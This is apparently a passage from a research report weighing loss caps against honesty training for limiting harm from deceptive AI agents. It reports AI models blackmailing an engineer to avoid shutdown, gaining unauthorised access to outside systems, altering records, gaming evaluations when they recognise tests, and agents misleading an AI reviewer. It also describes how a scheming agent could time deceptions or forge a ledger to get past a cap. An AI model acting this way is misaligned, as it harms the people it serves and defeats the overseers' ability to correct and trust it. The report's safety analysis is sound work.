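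In the paper's illustration, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now. With persistence at 80% and stealth at 40%, the government should act on any roll of 3 or more. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula raises the threshold to a roll of 4. If the stakes never change, the government should act at once and as often as it can.

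The model partly supports the worry that a schemer will wait. Losses are heavy-tailed, so the stakes are occasionally enormous, and a schemer's stealth would be low if the developer retrained it after first catching it deceiving. Its persistence is less certain. If a company replaces its agent every few months, a schemer has little time to pursue a hidden goal, so it would have more reason to act early, on smaller occasions, while a cap limits the damage.

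A cap also gives a schemer less reason to wait for a higher-stakes chance to deceive. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that a surprise breach is never worthwhile for either side. Similarly, under a working $100,000 limit, a deceptive agent can gain no more than $100,000 from any single payment, however long it waits.

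But this reply depends on the cap being reliable. If the limit is off for an hour a month, a schemer can gain far more in that hour than in any other, so the stakes are again very uneven and it has a reason to wait. The company could prevent this by having the bank hold all of the agent's payments whenever the limit is not working. It would pay some suppliers late, but the agent would no longer gain by waiting for the limit to fail.

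Waiting is not always a deceiver's best strategy. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013), a game-theory paper, builds on an earlier finding that imperfect monitoring tempts a player with private information to use up its advantage gradually. If staff check an AI agent's work only occasionally, the agent might gain more from many small deceptions than from one large one.

### Small steps and many copies

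A limit of $100,000 per payment does not stop an agent from misdirecting $10 million in a hundred payments. If the agent chose the amounts, it could reach the cap every time, and its 100 deceptions a year would cost nearly twelve times the $856,000 expected when the sizes are random and α is 0.8. Human frauds can grow similarly, like the hidden trading losses that destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995.

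Dividing the harm gives staff more chances to notice it. If they have a 5% chance of discovering the fraud at each payment, the agent would get about 20 payments through on average, costing the company about $2 million. It would have less than a 1% chance of completing all hundred. With a 1% chance of discovery at each payment, the average loss would be about $6.3 million. These figures assume that the checks are independent. But staff who accept one false invoice will probably accept a similar one, so the loss could be much closer to $10 million.

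Copies of one model could do as much harm, and if a shared flaw caused a capped loss at every customer on the same day, no company could warn the others. This could happen without the copies communicating, if they all tended to deceive in one kind of situation and met it at once, for example when a new tax form came into use. More often they would meet it at different times, and the first companies affected could warn other users by reporting their losses.

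Shared flaws matter for caps too when a company uses an AI system to check an agent's payments. Two checks that each miss 1% of deceptions would together miss only one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But if both checks use the same model, they may miss nearly the same cases, in which case the combined miss rate would stay close to 1%.

### Low-stakes alignment

If caps keep every loss small, a developer can concentrate on how its system behaves on average. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

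In such a setting, developers do not have to anticipate every dangerous situation. If an agent starts to deceive its employer about a new type of invoice, the losses are small at first. The developer adds those cases to the training data, and the agent's behaviour improves before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before the developer can train on its results, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than

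ρ × k × √T

Over a million decisions, √T is 1,000. If k is 1, the total shortfall is comparable to a thousand of the worst possible decisions instead of a million, up to a constant factor. The average shortfall per decision falls as the system makes more decisions. A lower cap reduces ρ, and faster checking and retraining reduce k, so lowering the cap tenfold improves the bound as much as retraining ten times as fast.

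The mathematical guarantee covers only simple learning problems with convex losses. Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly, but he starts by assuming that developers can score every decision correctly. The limit on damage must also hold for all the world's AI systems together, and they must be unable to corrupt their training or seize control quickly, which even a reliable transfer limit at one company cannot ensure.

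Under these conditions, caps let developers prevent a catastrophe by making average behaviour good, which suits training much better. But someone still has to recognise bad decisions. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, and warns that it could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand. Deception makes this more likely, because developers cannot train away a false report that they have marked as true.

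Herrmann (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Trusting an AI system with every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment of its values, but delegating a particular kind of task can be the best choice even if the system is significantly misaligned. A cap helps define such a task.

### When a person takes the irreversible action

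Limits on what an AI system can do will not prevent harm that a person does on its advice. An agent without access to a company's bank account might falsely tell the finance director that a supplier has a new account, and the director might send $5 million to it.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example. A hospital knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms 60%. It gives an AI system data that divide the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how likely the treatment is to help patients in each group. In the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients whom the treatment would help. A misaligned system reports that the treatment would help none of the smaller group and two-thirds of the larger one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The system cannot treat anyone itself, but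 its report leads the doctors to treat the 60% whom the treatment harms.

The hospital could still limit the harm by capping the share of patients its doctors may treat. With a cap of 40%, the false report could lead them to harm at most 40% of patients instead of 60%. An organisation that relies on an AI system's advice may therefore need to cap what its own staff can do.

### Delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown

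*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the newest version of this economic model, lets the AI system directly choose which patients to treat. A designer, such as the hospital, gains one point for each patient the treatment helps, loses one for each patient it harms, and gets nothing for each one left untreated. The designer knows the treatment's success rate in each group, such as each age group, but not which patients within the group will benefit. The AI system can work this out from further data. It is either fully aligned with the designer or tries to do as much harm as possible, and the designer does not know which.

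The designer has two safeguards. A treatment-rate limit fixes the share of each group that will receive treatment, and the AI system chooses which patients those are. An input restriction limits how much the system's data can reveal about who would benefit. Fudenberg and Liang compare the best case, where the system is aligned and the data are as useful as possible, with the worst case, where the system is misaligned and uses the data against the designer.

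With unrestricted data, treating fewer patients reduces the harm a misaligned system can do in the worst case and the good an aligned one can do in the best case by the same amount. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore exclude the system, and one who gives it less than half should rely on it fully.

Restricting an AI system's input data can improve the balance between possible gain and possible loss. In one example, a treatment helps four-ninths of a group. If the designer treats that share and gives the system unrestricted data, the result ranges from a gain of 4/9 of a point per patient to a loss of 4/9. If the designer instead treats one-sixth of the group and chooses data that doesn't let the system pick out any set of patients with a success rate below one-third, the result ranges from a gain of 1/6 to a loss of 1/18. The possible gain is then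 three times the possible loss.

The best restrictions are lopsided. If a treatment is unlikely to help most of a group, the designer should allow data that identify the patients who clearly need it but limit data that identify those it would clearly harm. This lets an aligned system still find patients to help and makes it harder for a misaligned one to find the patients it could hurt most. If the treatment is likely to help most of a group, the designer should do the reverse. The designer should also rely on the AI system first in groups where the known success rate is close to one-half, because the designer's own information is least useful there and the system can add the most relative to the harm it could do.

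The one-for-one result gives reason for caution about limiting how much work an AI system does, but not about capping the size of a loss. In the model, every wrong treatment does the same amount of harm, so there are no unusually large losses for a cap to limit. But the payments agent's losses differ by factors of thousands.

The model does reinforce the concern about copies. One misaligned system makes the decisions in every group where the designer relies on it, so spreading its work over more groups gives no protection. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems and repeated decisions for later research. Repeated decisions would let the designer learn from early results, but a schemer might behave well early on, so a good record on small payments would not by itself justify raising the agent's limit to $10 million.

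## Loss records: how severe AI failures and human frauds become

Whether a cap or honesty training saves a company more depends heavily on α, the tail index of its losses. Nobody appears to have estimated α for losses from AI deception. The public databases of AI incidents could hardly support an estimate, because they rarely record losses in dollars. Indirect evidence comes from trends in AI incidents, forecasts of rare failures, expert opinion, and banks' records of fraud and other losses.

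### What a tail estimate needs

Statisticians usually estimate α from the largest losses on record and ignore the rest. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025), a survey of such methods, uses marine liability claims as its example of a very heavy tail and analyses them partly with Hill's method. In this method, the statistician picks a large loss as a threshold, divides each bigger loss by it and takes the natural logarithm of each ratio. The estimate of α is one divided by the average of these logarithms.

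Suppose the threshold is $1 million and the five larger losses are $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold average about 1.13, so the estimate of α is 0.88. If the largest loss had been $5 million instead of $20 million, the estimate would have been 1.17. Changing that one loss therefore changes whether the average loss seems to be finite, which requires α to be above 1. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses used, so even a hundred large losses give a standard error of about 10% of α.

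Nobody has a record of a hundred large losses from AI deception with a dollar value for each. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two of the best-known public collections. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor uses language models to separate incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. Neither definition singles out deception. According to the same paper, AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

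Hill's method ignores small losses, so underreporting them would have little effect on a tail estimate, but missing large losses would distort it badly. Companies have an obvious reason to keep large losses quiet, and deceptions that nobody discovers are never recorded, however large the loss.

The closest thing to a severity estimate is *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which studies how harm is distributed across 1,498 incidents in an MIT dataset. The dataset rates each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. But the ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without showing how many times worse one is than another, and α depends entirely on those ratios.

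Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that insurers do not yet have histories of closed claims for AI agents. They therefore wrote fixed rules to estimate dollar losses from an agent's recorded actions, depending on the customer and what the agent could access. In tests on 1,000 real records of coding agents, reviewing or isolating the riskiest actions lowered the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. This is encouraging for caps, but the size of the reduction depends on the researchers' rules being right.

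Xu and colleagues point out that one model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a software migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. So there may be no single α for AI deception, and a company partly determines the tail of its own loss distribution when it decides what its agent may access.

An analyst without loss data can still assume a shape for the tail of the loss distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from the known losses of a similar system without AI, then adding a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail, and revise both as incidents occur. This approach is sensible for planning, but assuming a heavy tail and then presenting the resulting advantage of caps as a finding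 would be circular.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger ones

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether advanced AI is going wrong more or less often per unit of use, much as road-safety statistics give deaths per mile driven. They built indexes of incidents and usage for 2023 to 2025 and divided the first by the second.

The incident index averages four series: generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's reports on harmful content, Anthropic's reports on banned accounts and harmful content, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text AI systems process, and companies' spending on AI models. Company spending counts twice to offset the many consumer measures. Each series is set to 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year.

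By 2025 the incident index had risen to about 3.8 and the usage index to about 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Removing any one series still gives a fall of 69% to 89%. Of the 45 versions of the calculation that omit one or two series, 44 show a clear decline, and the exception is partly due to missing 2023 data.

The index is still weak evidence about deception. It mixes actual harm with lawsuits that allege harm and misuse attempts that companies blocked. Trout and colleagues also suspect that news coverage misses a growing share of incidents, which would exaggerate the improvement. They treat the result as descriptive because they have only three yearly points. Above all, the ratio does not measure the size of the losses.

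Trout and colleagues give examples of how severe AI failures can be. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. In 2025 Google faced a lawsuit from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which said it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of claims fabricated by Google's AI search feature. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions.

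These examples make it plausible that the worst cases are getting worse, but they don't show that the typical case has become more or less severe. More incidents would produce a larger worst case even if each incident were no more likely to be severe. With α at 0.8, a 3.8-fold rise in the number of incidents would raise the typical worst loss of the year about fivefold. The rise from an air fare to tens of millions of dollars is far greater, but Trout and colleagues picked the cases, and a sum claimed in court may exceed the actual loss. An invented refund policy may also be an honest error, which falls outside the definition of deception.

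They write that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers make little effort to control extreme risks. Their reasons are that agents are handling more consequential work and that many companies depend on a few model providers. They do not fit a distribution or give a value of α.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. The insurance industry would benefit from either finding, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and rising severity gives companies a reason to buy insurance. Readers can check the index against its published sources and sensitivity tests, but the severity claim is harder to check because it rests mainly on selected cases.

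Insurers handle an unknown tail of losses with a policy limit, which caps what they will pay and leaves the rest to the customer. If the payments company buys cover up to $10 million, the insurer bears most ordinary losses, but the company still bears the excess from any ruinous one. The company therefore has good reason to keep its agent from causing a loss above the limit.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

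A developer can search its own records for severe failures that never reached the news. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and in 2026 the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

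Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own security testing, other evaluations, training environments and similar sources, not from a sample of customers' use, so this is not the rate at which deployed models cause such incidents. All four occurred in exercises from one outside partner, in which the model had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products.

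The incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. That is one in 47,000, roughly 2,500 times the rate in the larger search. The earlier search also missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

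The true rate in deployment could be lower than either number, since few customers ask Claude to attack anything. It could also be higher than one in 120 million, because many deployed agents have the internet access that most test runs probably lacked. To estimate the rate, Anthropic would need a representative sample of customers' tasks and an estimate of how many incidents its search misses. Missed incidents are a real concern, since a separate test showed that one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

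Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The four cases are therefore better evidence about reckless and unauthorised action than about deception. Even if each case had a known monetary loss, four would be too few to estimate the tail of the loss distribution, because the standard error would be about half the estimate.

### Forecasting the worst failure from a smaller test

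A developer might test a model on a million tasks and then deploy it on billions. If one task in a hundred million triggers a terrible failure, the test will probably miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposed using how close the model comes to failing in the test to estimate how bad the worst deployment cases will be.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, set out the method in detail:

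1. The developer gives each test task a risk score, which measures how close the model comes to failure. If p is the probability of failure on a task, one possible score is −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. The developer ranks the scores and estimates how rare each one is. With 999 test tasks, about one task in 1,000 should score at least as high as the top score, two in 1,000 at least as high as the second, and so on.
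3. The developer plots the logarithm of these fractions against the highest scores, which often lie close to a straight line.
4. The developer extends the line to the number of tasks expected in deployment and reads off the score of the worst one.

In symbols, if S(τ) is the fraction of tasks that score above τ, the method assumes that for high scores

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

and estimates a and b from the test. Suppose one task in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 above −1.5. On the scale in the first step, these scores mean failure probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. The line rises by half a point each time tasks become ten times rarer, so one task in a million should score above 0, a failure probability of about 37%. The developer can forecast this without having seen a single failure.

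The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. The test scores are partly random, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high under the usual procedure. The true tail may be curved instead of straight. Deployment may also contain a rare and dangerous kind of task that the test lacks, in which case the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

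A better forecasting formula would not help if a model's behaviour on rare tasks cannot be predicted from its behaviour on common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to be more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small group that represents the test and a large group that represents deployment. They forecast the large group's worst scores from the small group and adjust the model to reduce the error. A model could become predictable by behaving badly on every task, so they use each task's score only to push the model towards lower risk on that task.

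The researchers tested the new training in two main settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and the training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that only minimised risk. In the other, a simulated agent had to cross a grid with rare traps, and the squared error fell 14-fold, about as much as when the researchers trained the agent directly for better performance. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell about eightfold in the first setting and fourfold in the second. The new training also lowered worst-case risk about as much as training to minimise risk did, or more.

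These results come from small models and artificial tasks, none of which measured deception. They still suggest that training can change a model's worst behaviour as well as its average, provided that it includes the rare kinds of task. A scheming model that recognised tests would make the forecast unreliable, because it would behave differently in tests than in deployment.

A risk score also doesn't measure the loss in dollars. A 37% chance of lying about a $50 invoice gets a higher risk score than a 0.1% chance of lying about a $10 million transfer, but the expected cost is less than $20 for the invoice and $10,000 for the transfer. A company would have to combine the scores with the money at stake in each task before it could estimate α or decide where to set a cap.

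### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly about severity. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The panel had 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one.

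For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines the levels across ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under $10,000 | At most minor injuries |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries |
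| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | More than 1 million deaths |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception along with weapons development, cyberattacks and other abilities. They gave weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, power centralisation 18.0%, competition between developers 16.6% and false information 12.8%.

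The experts also put much of their probability on the middle of the scale. For dangerous capabilities, the mean severity was 3.49 out of 5. Without the 21.5% assigned to catastrophe, the average is about 3.1, close to "substantial". So the panel expected considerable harm even without a catastrophe and disagreed mostly about the extreme outcomes.

In a second scenario, organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 9% for AI misalignment, to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7% for competition between developers. Every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

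The experts seem to have expected improvement at every level of severity, so this doesn't support caps in particular. The chance of catastrophe from false information could have fallen by at most 7.8 points, from 12.8% to 5%. Even if all 7.8 points had moved to "negligible", mean severity would have fallen by only 0.31, less than the smallest fall for any risk. The experts must therefore have expected smaller harms to become less likely or less serious too, which training might achieve.

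Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work, and each expert may have imagined different ones. For dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 21.5% to about 12% with either a 44% cut in the rate of disasters or a cap that worked in 44% of the worst cases.

These probabilities also cannot give a tail index, because they cover the total harm from a risk over five years. When Saeri and colleagues tested the survey, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A total of $100 billion could come from one disaster or from a million frauds of $100,000 each, which a cap of $100,000 per deception would not reduce.

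The percentages are opinions and may be pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### What banks have lost

The data on human deception are much better, because regulators have made banks collect data on operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, mistakes, failed systems and outside events. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, a study for the Bank of Italy, Moscadelli (2004) analysed about 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported for 2002. He fitted a tail to the losses in each of eight business lines. Statisticians in this field report a shape parameter, ξ, which equals 1/α.

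In six of the eight lines, α was below 1, so the fitted model for those lines had no finite average loss. The estimates ranged from about 0.72 in commercial banking to 1.18 in asset management. α was about 0.85 in trading and sales and about 0.81 in payment and settlement, the line closest to the invented payments agent's work. If AI deception had a similar tail, a reliable cap would do far more good than halving the rate.

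But Moscadelli's estimates for each line of business combine internal and external fraud with errors, lawsuits, system failures and damage to buildings. The most expensive cases in a line may have involved no deception.

Statisticians also dispute whether to use models with an infinite average. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) showed, for example, that under such a model, combining two lines of business can raise the capital a bank seems to need above the sum for the two separately, so diversification appears to make the bank less safe. They warned that an estimate below 1 can arise when an analyst mixes different kinds of losses or when a few unusual cases contaminate the data.

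The tail of large losses can be harmful even though no bank can lose more than everything it has and owes. With α at 0.8, the payments company's cap still worked better than halving the rate when the largest possible loss was only $10 million.

*Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) examined 84,373 cyber incidents, of which only 3,978, or under 5%, had a known loss. Most of the known losses were moderately small, and a few were very large. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fit the losses best for every type of incident. This distribution always has a finite average, but it has no single tail index because its tail becomes steadily lighter at larger losses.

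The difference is hard to see in ordinary data. Consider a hypothetical lognormal distribution with a median loss of $10,000 and a standard deviation of 2.5 on the natural-log scale. Around $1 million, its tail falls about as fast as a Pareto tail with an α of 0.9. The equivalent α is about 1.6 around $100 million and about 2.3 around $10 billion. An analyst who had seen few losses above $1 million could easily conclude that the average loss was infinite, when it was about $228,000.

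This dispute may matter less to the choice between safeguards than it first seems, because a cap can be well worth having even if the average loss is finite. With the same lognormal distribution, a perfect cap of $100,000 removes about 86% of expected loss, so training would have to prevent that share of deceptions to match it.

### Barings and the trader who kept the records

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 with losses of about £827 million from one trader's hidden positions. The trader, Nick Leeson, traded futures in the bank's Singapore office. His job was to profit from small price differences between exchanges, and he had no authority to leave the bank exposed to market movements overnight. If this limit had worked, his losses could not have become large.

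The limit failed because Leeson also ran the department that settled and recorded the trades. He hid losing positions in an account meant for errors and reported profits to London. Managers compared his reports with the limit and saw nothing wrong. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the settlement work away from him, but the bank had not done so when it collapsed.

Britain's Board of Banking Supervision traced how the hidden losses at Barings grew. They were about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994, then roughly quadrupled in the next two months. If someone independent had compared the bank's records with the exchange's at the end of 1993, Barings might have lost less than 3% of what it eventually did.

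The same weakness would make a cap on an AI agent ineffective. If a payments agent keeps the ledger that staff use to check its spending limit, it can get past the limit with a false entry, and the leak probability for a deliberate deception is close to 1. A bank that counts the money itself does not rely on the agent's records. More honesty training might make a false entry less likely, but separate records would limit the damage from the first false entry.

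### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The banks in Moscadelli's data already had spending limits, audits and second signatures, so his estimates describe the losses that occurred despite those controls. An AI agent with fewer controls could have a heavier tail of losses, while one that can pay only small invoices would have a much lighter tail, regardless of its character.

People and AI agents may also deceive for different reasons. A trader who has hidden one loss has a motive to take larger risks to win the money back, which helps explain how Leeson's losses grew. An agent that falsely reports a failed step as complete may have no interest in the sum involved. The loss would then depend on which task the agent happened to be doing, and the tail of the loss distribution would follow the sums at stake in the company's tasks. A scheming agent that waited for a large payment would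 be more like a human fraudster.

Leeson was one man, and his losses grew over more than two years. Records of separate human frauds are weak evidence about a shared AI flaw that strikes a thousand companies at once. Trout and colleagues note that employees fall for scams too, but nobody updates and deploys all their minds at the same time.

Investigators have an advantage with AI because they can restart a model partway through a recorded incident, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently, as Anthropic did with its own cases. Nobody could rerun Leeson's decisions from the end of 1993 to learn what would have stopped him.

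## Experiments on making deception rarer

Researchers measure how far training reduces deception by AI by testing a model, changing its training and testing it again. Some of these experiments have greatly reduced the rate of deception, but few have measured how serious the remaining deceptions were.

### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers wrote a short set of principles against strategic deception and covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from these principles before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold drop for each.

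For the invented payments company, a thirtyfold cut in the rate of deception would do nearly as much good as a perfect $100,000 cap if the tail index is 0.8, because the cap is then equivalent to a 36-fold cut. With a lighter tail, the training would do far more good than the cap. But this assumes that the training removes large and small deceptions equally, which the study doesn't establish. Rare but serious failures remained after training, and because the measured rate counts every covert action once, it doesn't show whether the serious ones also became thirty times rarer. If their rate fell by less, the average remaining deception was worse than before.

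### Models that recognise a test

The study also found that the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing their alignment. They took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of this, so the researchers could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the fall in covert actions.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model never deceives when it recognises a test and deceives 10% of the time otherwise. Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so its measured deception rate is 8%. After training, it recognises 90% of tests, and the measured rate falls to 1%, although the model would still deceive its users as often as before.

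Developers still have this problem with models newer than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, distinguishes two forms. In "metagaming", a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In "oversight gaming", it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI counts metagaming only when the model puts it into words, so the count would miss a model that recognised a test without saying so.

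### Training against blackmail

Anthropic's best-known tests of this kind put a model in a fictional company and give it a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour away, mostly in experimental versions of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

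Researchers first generated dilemmas much like those in the tests and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model declined to misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

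The low rates were partly misleading, because training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such imitations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

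Training data that looked nothing like the test worked better. One dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, cut the misbehaviour rate to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in the separate audits. A model had improved the advice by rewriting each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was about 19 times higher.

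In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This looks much weaker than a fall to 1%, but the stories were not aimed at blackmail, so the improvement is more likely to extend to other situations. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results.

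These figures show the share of test runs in which the model misbehaved, not how serious the misbehavior was. A model that blackmails someone in 19% of runs still commits blackmail in each of those runs, so there is no reason to think the remaining cases were mild. Blackmail is also a less suitable stand-in for deception than framing someone for a crime, because a blackmailer can tell the truth.

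Anthropic has since reported progress on the blackmail tests and new failures in other simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. These actions fit the definition of deception better than blackmail does, and a company would find them harder to notice.

### AI systems that design the training

Making deception rarer takes a lot of researchers' time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried giving this work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and saw the resulting scores before trying again. The ten failures included deception, which the study defines as a model under pressure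 stating something it privately knows to be false.

An agent's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that its method closed. For each test, this is

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the test scores for each failure with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on even one test, the combined score is zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

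Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods against deception closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs. Across the ten failures, the figure ranged from 26% to 96%. Methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers closed 20% of the gap for deception on average, although the best of these came much closer to the agents' result. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents made more than 150 attempts.

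The improvement also appeared in a test the agents had never seen and in a model 4.5 times larger, so it is unlikely that the agents had just found a way to pass particular tests. Using several tests seems to have been essential, because the gains from improving the score on only one did not generalise.

If the test score were the share of honest answers, closing 85% of the gap would mean an 85% cut in the rate of deception. For the payments company, that would be better than a perfect $100,000 cap if the tail index is 1.1, where the cap is equivalent to a 57% cut, but worse if the index is 0.8, where the cap is equivalent to a 97% cut. Running five agents for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, at roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that train the model.

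The deception experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a very small model by current standards. A separate trial was closer to real use. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, and it was scored on all ten failures together. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

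Like Kutasov and colleagues, they did not measure severity, so a lie about a trivial fact and a lie that could ruin someone would lower a test score by the same amount. The method also needs a test to improve on, and the researchers acknowledge that some failures are too rare or too new to have one. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt would take much longer than half an hour. Automated research is therefore likely to work best on common, well-understood deceptions and to leave the worst ones, which cause most of the losses when the tail is heavy.

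The agents themselves sometimes deceived, and a monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most were harmless-sounding attempts to get a luckier score by resubmitting the same model, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, though the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

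### From 80% to 30%

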